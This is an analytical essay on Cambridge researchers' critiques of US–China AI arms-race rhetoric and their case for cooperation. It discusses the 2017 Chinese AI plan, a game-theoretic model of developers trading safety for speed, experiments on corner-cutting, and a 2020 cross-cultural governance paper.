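# Cambridge critiques of AI arms-race rhetoric and the case for US–China cooperation on AI

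## The AI race claim and its critics at Cambridge

The AI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach some decisive point in artificial intelligence (AI) first, and that the loser will suffer lasting harm. American technology executives, defence contractors and officials adopted it after 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan for national leadership in AI. The narrative has since become a premise of American policy. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the plan's opening sentence, which places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance".

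Researchers at the University of Cambridge have disputed the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race for almost as long as Americans have made it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the most persistent of them, argues that the claim is partly false and that repeating it makes a dangerous race more likely. He and his colleagues also think the two countries could cooperate on AI more than most people assume. How far they are right depends a good deal on what "race" means, since people use the word for at least four different things.

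### Four meanings of "race"

In its mildest sense, "race" means that firms and states compete in AI, which hardly anyone disputes. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, quotes the writer Dan Wang, who puts China behind the United States "but not by years". This kind of competition has no finishing line, just as car makers and drug companies compete permanently and nobody expects one of them to win outright.

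An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each side expands because the other does. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That article comes from the critics' side, as its writer is a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's. The increase alone does not establish an arms race, because a defence ministry may buy more AI when the technology improves or contractors lobby well. Establishing one also requires evidence that each side is reacting to the other. Some of that evidence comes from officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, ordered AI into a range of military systems on the ground that military AI "is going to be a race".

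Others mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. They believe that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In their view, this race does have a finishing line, and coming second is close to losing everything. Transformer traces the idea's rise in Washington to the Biden years, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when senior officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly.

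David Sacks, formerly the Trump White House's AI czar, has defined winning differently, as the point when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That is a contest over diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy or of one country's AI products across the world. The winner gains market share and influence over technical standards.

Those who see a race to AGI and those who see a race for diffusion both say they want to beat China, but they recommend opposite policies, most visibly on export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making machines abroad. A government that believes in a race to AGI has reason to deny its rival the chips that supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The Biden administration did this in October 2022. If the race is for diffusion, a government has reason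 to sell those chips so that Chinese AI runs on American hardware. Sacks has argued along these lines, as has the chip maker Nvidia, which profits from chip sales.

People can easily mistake evidence of ordinary competition for evidence of a race to AGI, as the case of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and disclosed little about its methods. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. This was good evidence that a Chinese laboratory could compete near the frontier. Sacks took it to show that "the race was very competitive" and that President Trump had been right to rescind his predecessor's executive order on AI. Anyone who takes "the race" to mean a race to AGI will conclude that China is close behind in a contest for dominance.

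R1 supports that conclusion only if Beijing is steering its companies towards AGI and whoever gets there first can keep the others out. One company's model is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions. The episode is evidence against a lasting lead, since DeepSeek needed only four months to master an approach that OpenAI had tried to keep to itself. Arbel and Tokson use the case to make this point. Sacks may not have been thinking of AGI, given how he defines winning elsewhere, but his sentence can be read either way.

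### How belief in a race can produce one

The critics' larger worry is what people do once they believe in a race. This involves two mechanisms, which writers on AI tend to conflate.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, the United States might build AI into its command systems because it fears that China will do the same. Chinese planners can see the systems but not the motive, so they prepare for the worst by building their own. American officials then take the Chinese build-up as confirmation of their original fear and ask for more money. Both countries end up less safe, though neither set out to threaten the other. AI is prone to this problem because much of it is dual-use. An air force could use the same chips and models as a hospital, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of them a programme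 is for. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of academic and policy writing, traces the cold-war framing largely to officials and commentators who regard these dual-use capabilities as key to national security.

A self-fulfilling prophecy, by contrast, is a false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. For example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In the AI version, Americans announce that China is racing to AGI when it is not. Washington then restricts exports, and American companies build faster and test less. Chinese leaders, who had other priorities, infer from this that AGI must be a decisive prize, and they begin to race.

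The two mechanisms call for different remedies. If the problem is a false belief about China, accurate information might stop it early. A security dilemma can arise even between governments that hold no false beliefs, since each may be right that it cannot be sure of the other. They would then need some way to check each other's conduct. Arbel and Tokson connect the two mechanisms by arguing that race talk "manufactures" a security dilemma that might not otherwise have existed.

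They put this forward as something that may happen, and there is little direct evidence for it, though Transformer reports one suggestive incident. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This might be what an early stage of the prophecy looks like, but the evidence is a single remark.

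The idea has supporters well outside Ó hÉigeartaigh's circle. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank on security policy, published a warning that countries that believe they are in a race will all rush unsafe AI systems into use. Another Cambridge group, at the Bennett School (2026), published an anthology whose contributors argue that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. This seems to understate the importance of accuracy. If China had been racing to AGI all along, American talk of a race would not have brought that about. The date of the evidence also matters, because critics can always attribute signs of Chinese racing in 2026 to the narrative. A fair test has to include what Chinese officials intended before the American reaction reached them.

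### China's 2017 plan and the American reaction

The main document from that early period is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council (its cabinet) issued on 20 July 2017. The plan set goals in three stages (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

| By | Goal for AI in China | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced world levels | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
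| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China the world's "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

In its plan, the State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition", sought a "first-mover advantage" for China and listed national defence among the intended uses. It said it was acting because the major developed countries were issuing their own AI strategies and trying to seize the initiative. Officials in Beijing therefore saw foreign AI policy as a bid for advantage before anyone in Washington had responded to the plan. An account in which American rhetoric starts the race would leave this out.

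Other passages fit the idea of a race less well. The drafters admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading specialists. They wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and scheduled the first laws and ethical norms for the same years as the industrial targets. None of the goals set for the three stages is AGI, although the research topics for 2030 include brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence.

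The translators disagreed somewhat about the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre argued that it was "not a moonshot", because a moonshot has a single clear objective. He thought it was closer to a Christmas list, with some items included to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He considered it a mistake to read the plan as a ploy for world domination, since it was mostly about Chinese problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country and transport in crowded cities. He thought it equally wrong to dismiss the plan as paperwork, since real money would follow. Elsa Kania gave a less reassuring view in the same brief. She stressed the policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian and military institutions share resources and advances. She expected the Chinese armed forces to use it to prepare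 for "intelligentized" warfare, and thought China might surpass the United States.

The text supports both readings. The plan is strong evidence that China meant to compete, and its targets for industrial output and everyday applications show an interest in diffusion. It contains some evidence of military ambition but very little of a race to AGI. The competition also did not depend on the plan, since Chinese technology companies had put "great time and treasure" into AI well before the government set any targets (Triolo and Goodrich, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, 2018).

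In the United States, the 2030 goal drew most of the attention. A sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described the country as standing "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the boldest claim. According to *New Yorker* reporting cited by Transformer, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The goals that the State Council set in the summer of 2017 include no such project.

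### The Cambridge centres and their two theses

Cambridge researchers responded within months. By mid-November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had written *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which warned about race rhetoric. Both were then running research centres at the university, according to the *Best Paper Award* notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of CSER, which works on risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Stephen Cave was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. Both centres are now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

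Ó hÉigeartaigh earned a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin, then ran research programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), he set up CSER with its founders from 2013 to 2015, led its main research projects until 2020 and returned as acting director from 2021 to 2023. CSER says he also helped to develop CFI in 2015. He directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a joint programme of the two centres. Its staff try to work out which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, and make recommendations to governments and companies.

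He is now a professor at CFI. In 2026 he joined the panel of 60 independent experts who advise on the European Union's AI Act, and the European Commission reports that the panel's members have nominated him as chair. He also co-chairs the programme on international AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That work gives him better access to Chinese researchers than most Western commentators have, but also a professional stake in the view that cooperation with them is worthwhile.

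The group argues that the race narrative is overstated and, separately, that it is dangerous, though at first it put more weight on the danger. In the abstract of *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's, and concentrated on dangers such as corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, made a stronger factual claim in The Wire China, writing that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They accepted that rivalry in AI was inevitable for now, so evidence of a large state programme aimed at AGI would weaken their argument, but evidence of ordinary competition does not. A defender of racing could accept their account of present Chinese policy and still worry that the policy will change. To show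 that the narrative is dangerous, the critics also need evidence that it changes what governments and companies do, beyond the haste that commercial rivalry would produce anyway.

The Cambridge critics also argue that useful cooperation is possible. Scholars from Cambridge and Beijing made this case in a joint 2020 paper. In the summary published by CSER, they name mistrust as one of the biggest barriers and attribute it at least partly to misunderstanding. They think some matters, such as safety standards, may need global consensus, but they want to protect cultural differences on others. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke repeated the argument in 2025, finding "far more scope for cooperation than is often understood". The argument depends heavily on how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding. Translation and academic exchange, which the scholars recommended in 2020, can reduce mistrust that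 comes from ignorance, but they would do much less for two governments that understand each other well and want incompatible things.

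## 2017–2018: The first warning about race rhetoric

In 2017, race rhetoric about AI also came from outside the United States. Vladimir Putin said that year that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", the starkest form of the race narrative, in which a single winner takes everything. By 2019, according to CNAS, Putin's view was commonplace in the world's capitals, and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives.

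Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's five-page paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* appeared in the proceedings of a February 2018 conference on AI and ethics in New Orleans, where it shared the prize for best paper. They had noticed that people increasingly spoke of AI as a race for strategic advantage, sometimes in a military context but also more broadly. They accepted that some of the racing was real, citing China's plans and the competition among industrial research groups for a limited pool of talented researchers.

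"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" (2018) considers the dangers of race rhetoric alongside those of an actual race. These are separate problems because either can exist without the other. Rhetoric might do damage even when nobody is racing. For example, a legislator who wants mandatory safety tests may drop the idea on hearing that a foreign rival will not wait, even if the rival has no such project. Two companies may also race hard without any rhetoric, because the first to market earns most of the money.

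Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked what AI researchers could do about these risks. Researchers were a sensible audience in 2017 because, if laboratories were short of talented people, those people had some influence over their working conditions and how their employers described the work to officials. To encourage collaboration and responsible progress, the paper also looked briefly at other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI. This is more practical than asking people to stop talking about races, since an official who has to justify a budget will need some way to explain why the work matters. But a new description helps only if the old one was affecting what people did. If companies cut corners because the first to finish gets the reward, they will probably keep doing so however the competition is described.

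### Why a race leads developers to cut corners

Four years before the Cambridge paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) to show how developers who all want to avoid a disaster could still run a high risk of one. They published it through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ó hÉigeartaigh worked before moving to Cambridge, and thanked him for his help.

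In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

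A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − d. It would then win, and the win would be worth about s − d to it, because that is the chance that its less careful AI works. If it holds back instead, the leader wins, and the leader's AI works with probability s. The laggard values that outcome at 1 − e, so holding back is worth s(1 − e). The laggard does better by overtaking when

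s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more, without giving the laggard a reason to reduce its own safety and overtake. The highest such level is s = min(1, d/e), and the probability of disaster is then 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for teams that know one another's capabilities.

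Here is how it works out when the leader is ahead by 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Value to the laggard of holding back, s(1 − e) | Value to the laggard of overtaking, s − d | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

The laggard's two values are equal in each row because the leader takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake.

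Neither team would choose the 80% risk if it could settle the matter in advance. They reach it by small steps, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a ratchet. Suppose that e = 1 and both teams start with complete safety. The laggard can win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, and it does so because it places no value on the leader's success. The leader then gives up a little safety to get back in front. They keep undercutting each other until the leader is down to 0.2. The laggard could now overtake only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make disaster certain, so it stops. The leader wins, as it would have if both teams had kept all their precautions, but its AI now has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

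### What race talk could change

Someone who says that the loser of the AI race will suffer lasting harm is in effect saying that enmity (e) is high, though the model does not include rhetoric and Armstrong and colleagues did not discuss it. If officials and developers come to believe this claim, the risk of disaster rises even if the technology and the lead stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that people can also reduce enmity, for instance by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects.

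The harm from extra enmity is very uneven. With a lead of 0.2, raising e from 0 to 0.2 does no damage, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 takes the risk of disaster from zero to 60%, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only another 20 percentage points. Race rhetoric would therefore do most harm between rivals who distrust each other mildly, and can add little risk where both sides already think that losing means ruin. The force of the 2018 warning thus depends on how hostile the US and China already were. If they were close to e = 1 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan, the rhetoric could do little further harm. If their attitudes to AI in particular were still unsettled, it could have made a large difference.

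Exaggerated talk of a close race can also do harm without making anyone more hostile, because it can lead developers to underestimate the lead. An American laboratory that hears that China is right behind will think it has less room for precautions. At e = 0.5, a leader who believes its lead is 0.1 when it is really 0.2 will lower its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%.

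Defenders of racing can use the same formula. At e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.8 can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. Someone who believes hostility towards Beijing is justified might conclude that America should widen its lead, perhaps through export controls, and put less effort into reducing enmity. That inference is reasonable, but the model cannot be used to test whether the policy would work, because it fixes each team's capability before the race begins. It therefore leaves out the possibility that trying to pull ahead makes the rival work faster or trust the leader less.

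### The assumptions behind the result

The model assumes that the first team to build the AI determines the outcome for everyone, and that the other teams gain nothing except whatever satisfaction they take in the winner's success. The result therefore applies to a race to AGI, if AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, but hardly at all to a contest over the diffusion of AI.

The model also assumes that precautions slow development. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk falls when capability matters more to the outcome and skimping on precautions matters less. Some safety work probably improves a product, since customers dislike unreliable software, so a developer has less to gain by skipping it. The model applies best to precautions that bring no commercial benefit, such as a long delay to look for dangers that customers would never notice.

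Another assumption is that the teams cannot make binding promises. There is no regulator or treaty, and no later round in which one team could punish the other for cheating. This matters because an enforceable agreement would be in both teams' interests. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. If both could commit to complete safety, the leader would still win, but the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard. Even at e = 1, the laggard would lose nothing by agreeing. This is a strong argument for cooperation, even between rivals who dislike each other, provided each can check that the other is keeping its promise.

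One result about information surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it complicates the case for openness. They compared teams that know one another's capabilities with teams that know nobody's, not even their own. A team without this information has to choose its safety level, s, by averaging over every position it might be in. Suppose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by the same amount, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a loss. The drawback is a slightly greater chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = 1/(en), or at complete safety if that value exceeds 1.

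With two teams at full enmity (e = 1), this gives a 50% chance of disaster. When the teams know everyone's capabilities, the chance rises to 67%, averaged over all the leads that might arise. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 42%. Adding competitors raises them, to 80% and 83% with five teams at full enmity.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about who is ahead is dangerous because teams that can see they are nearly level know that a small cut in precautions will decide the race. Rivals should still share some information, because secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, gets in the way of trust and of any agreement that depends on it. An inspector's report covering only each side's precautions would be much more useful to the rivals, since it would give them a way to keep a promise about safety.

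The model also omits the danger of somebody winning. A government that built a powerful AI safely and used it to dominate every other country would get the maximum score of 1. The calculation excludes the people it dominated unless they belong to a rival team. Anyone concerned about the concentration of power therefore has reason to worry about the race even when the formula gives a zero probability of disaster.

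### Testing messages on the public

Researchers have since tested parts of this argument, but they have not shown that rhetoric changes behaviour when incentives stay the same. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) came closest to testing the rhetoric itself, with a survey of American opinion published in *Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 2,000 people recruited through the polling firm YouGov, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, which housed their research centre.

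GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the report's chapter on China, describes the experiment. Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in such things as autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some then read one of three versions of a short news article. One quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

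Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

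The articles made little difference, except for the Musk version, which lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. This is some evidence that a warning about arms races can reduce public support for one. The evidence would be stronger if the Hawking article, which carried the same warning about war, had also lowered agreement.

 The researchers also made six comparisons (three articles and two policies), and one striking result among six may owe something to luck.

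The nationalist article did not noticeably increase support for military AI. The survey could not show whether race rhetoric affects the public, because the researchers had just told every participant, including those who read no article, that an arms race was beginning. This left no comparison group that had not heard about a race. The survey also measured opinions about policy rather than the actions of laboratories or ministries.

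Zhang and Dafoe's survey is useful mainly as a record of what Americans thought early in the period. Asked to compare American and Chinese AI research with that of other industrialised countries, 46% rated America's above average or best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's. In July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, though many were unsure. In the same poll, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The two surveys used different questions, so they do not measure a trend exactly. Race rhetoric may have helped persuade people that China is ahead, but so may the success of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

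### Testing corner-cutting in a game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied behaviour directly by recruiting people online to play a game for money. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. They played in pairs, each as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

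Winners who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything they had earned in the game to a setback. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that players would be more careful at 90%. The researchers had also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe, but it did not. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

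Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This looks like the ratchet in the 2013 model. The finding is tentative, however, because in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was much smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

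The finding in their title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 otherwise). In a simpler version of the analysis, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these results are exploratory and do not establish cause and effect. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the new predictions registered in advance before policymakers could put much weight on them.

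Even a successful repeat would measure the effect of incentives and rivals' behaviour, not of rhetoric. All players read the same instructions apart from the figure for the maximum risk, so all of them read that they were competing for supremacy. To test the effect of rhetoric, researchers could keep the payoffs the same and tell half the pairs that they were in a race for supremacy and the other half that they were two companies developing a technology at the same time. If the first group chose Unsafe more often, the words would be responsible, although the heads of AI companies might react differently from strangers playing for a few pounds.

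The game also differs from the 2013 model in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster in the model is equally bad for everybody. Fernández Domingos and Han built their own model to explore what happens as the risk to that player rises. When the maximum risk was 60%, the best strategy was to begin with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. At 90%, it was to begin with Safe and then copy. This suggests that making developers pay for their own accidents, for instance through legal liability, might prevent a race to the bottom from starting. But the players' behaviour did not support this, since they were no more careful at 90% than at 60%.

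### Racing without enmity or false beliefs

Economists have also asked whether companies would cut corners on safety even if nobody framed AI development as a national struggle. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are at the University of Chicago, and Polborn is at Vanderbilt (UChicago Harris, 2026).

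They found that spreading the same total resources over more firms leads the industry as a whole to spend more on speed, which makes AGI more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. They also found that once the number of firms passes a critical point, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing.

This resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model that more teams usually mean more danger, but here the danger does not depend on enmity between the firms. Firms can understand the odds perfectly well and still race, because one that slows down on its own makes it more likely that another gets there first. If this is a fair picture of the AI industry, persuading everyone to drop the language of races would not be enough to stop them racing.

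Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest remedies that change the incentives, including mergers, regulation of resources, ways for firms to commit themselves to caution, and a cautious public developer. They find that such measures can help in some circumstances but not all. Several would be hard for one country to carry out alone. The US government could encourage American laboratories to merge, for example, but they would still face competition from Chinese ones.

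## 2020: The paper with Chinese co-authors on barriers to cooperation

Any AI safety agreement that binds both American and Chinese developers will need some trust between the two countries. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, five researchers from Cambridge and Beijing (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) traced part of the existing mistrust to misunderstanding and proposed ways for universities to reduce it. The paper came out in *Philosophy & Technology* in May 2020, and also in Chinese.

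Three of the authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu, worked at CFI in Cambridge. Yi Zeng worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute that develops AI models, and Zhe Liu at Peking University. All but Whittlestone also belonged to a joint body in Beijing, the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance. By 2022 Zeng sat on China's national committee for AI governance, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*. His position gave the group a way to reach Chinese policymakers, though it may also have limited how freely he could criticise them.

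The paper grew out of a workshop in July 2019. The participants came from universities in Britain, mainland China, Hong Kong and Japan, and from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute's China centre. Several knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. The authors did not claim that the participants represented opinion in their home countries. The participants had chosen to do cross-border work, so their views are weak evidence of how defence ministries think.

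### Why the authors paired the West with East Asia

The authors looked at mistrust between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. These regions led in AI and had most of the influence over its ethics and governance. For example, they accounted for 22 of the 28 countries participating in the main international committee on AI standards. People also increasingly described relations between these regions as a race. The authors accepted that a full account would have to include countries that mostly import AI and have less power over it.

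This pairing makes culture look more important than it probably is. Japan and South Korea share some philosophical heritage with China, but they are American allies and the race narrative is not about them. If differences between Eastern and Western thought caused most of the mistrust, Americans would presumably worry about Japanese AI too.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues named two roots of the mistrust between the United States and China. One was a history of political tension, which had become much worse in recent years, and the other was a belief that the two countries' philosophical traditions had given them irreconcilable values. Some American officials encouraged that belief. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, head of policy planning at the State Department, called the rivalry "a fight with a really different civilization". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues aimed most of their remedies at the belief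 about values and left power and political tension largely to later research.

### How much misunderstanding explains

The paper's central claim is that misunderstandings play a bigger part in undermining trust, relative to fundamental disagreements, "than is often supposed". This is weaker than saying that misunderstandings do more damage than disagreements. Suppose most people attribute a tenth of the mistrust to misunderstanding, and the true share is a third. The authors would be right, but clearing up every misunderstanding would still leave two-thirds of the mistrust.

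They did not try to measure the share, but they cited survey research in which Americans and Chinese each held mistaken ideas about the other nation. They also noted that Chinese researchers usually read English, while few Western researchers read Chinese. A book on AI strategy by the company Tencent, which discussed ethics and governance at length, received little coverage in English. Chinese observers also made mistakes, such as treating the United States as typical of the West and missing how differently Europe regulates privacy.

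Most of the paper's evidence is examples of Chinese policies that it says Westerners misread, so its argument depends a lot on whether it is right about those examples.

### The 2017 plan in translation

DigiChina translated the plan's 2030 goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The authors preferred "a primary AI innovation center of the world", a version they took from the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and from participants in their workshop. The authors thought DigiChina's version had helped Americans to read the plan as a bid for dominance. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, told an audience in 2017 that the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and said their government had announced this itself.

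Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "a" and "the", and the softer "a" is at least as good a reading. But Schmidt went well beyond either version. The plan's aim of leading the world in AI was also ambitious with either article. Fu Ying had some reason to prefer a gentle reading, and the authors granted that the difference in wording was small in one sense. The example shows that Schmidt exaggerated, but it is weaker evidence that a translation led him to do so.

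### Social credit, privacy and spending

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, not the single scheme scoring each of 1.4 billion citizens that many Western writers had described. They said that financial institutions issued most of the scores and that many of the measures dealt with fraud and corruption in local government. They added that there might be genuine reasons for concern about the system, then and later.

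This correction still holds, since China has not introduced a single score for everyone. But the blacklists are real, and Chinese courts can stop people who ignore their judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Someone who learns that there is no national score may still object to the blacklists.

The authors also disputed the idea that China is careless about data privacy. In November 2019 the Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet privacy standards, and it investigated 683 over the year. China's legal protections have grown stronger since the paper was published, as the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. The United States still had no federal law covering all types of personal data when the journalist Miranda Gabbott wrote about the paper in 2023 (Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*).

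But the app bans concern what companies may do with data. The ministry that imposed them also runs China's police, and punishing a company for collecting too much data does not limit what the police collect. Westerners who say China has weak privacy protection are often thinking of the state, and the example does not show that they are wrong about that.

The authors also warned that widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research might be wrong by a factor of ten. The warning was useful for estimates made before 2020, but it doesn't show how much China spends now.

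### Where countries need to agree

Better understanding would still leave some disagreements, and the authors did not think countries had to resolve them all. In healthcare, for example, doctors and patients in different cultures may weigh the same risks and benefits differently. The authors thought separate standards for medical AI might be both possible and necessary, and they did not want one or two powerful countries to impose their values on the rest.

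The paper treats agreement as much more important for military AI. A system that selects and attacks targets automatically might break humanitarian law. Automation could also make a crisis unfold too fast for people to judge it. Each country may gain a military advantage from such systems while all become less safe. The paper also calls for agreement where a system is built in one region and used in another.

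Even deciding which issues belong on which list requires cooperation. An American official might see facial recognition in policing as a question of universal rights, while a Chinese official might call it a domestic matter. The paper offers no test to settle such a dispute. Its authors treated sorting the issues as work for researchers from several cultures, which is sensible for medical standards but would be difficult for anything that affects how a government keeps power.

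### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

The paper's most useful idea is that people can support the same rule without sharing the beliefs behind it. Suppose two governments require developers to test medical AI before hospitals use it, one because it believes patients have a right to safe treatment and the other mainly because it fears that accidents would cause unrest. Developers would still have to run the same tests in both countries.

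Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this idea from law and philosophy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a particular decision but disagree about general principles. The philosopher John Rawls wrote of an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same norms for different reasons. Charles Taylor applied the idea to human rights. Both Western philosophy and Buddhism can support the same rights, even though many Western philosophers give human beings a special place in the cosmos and Buddhists generally do not.

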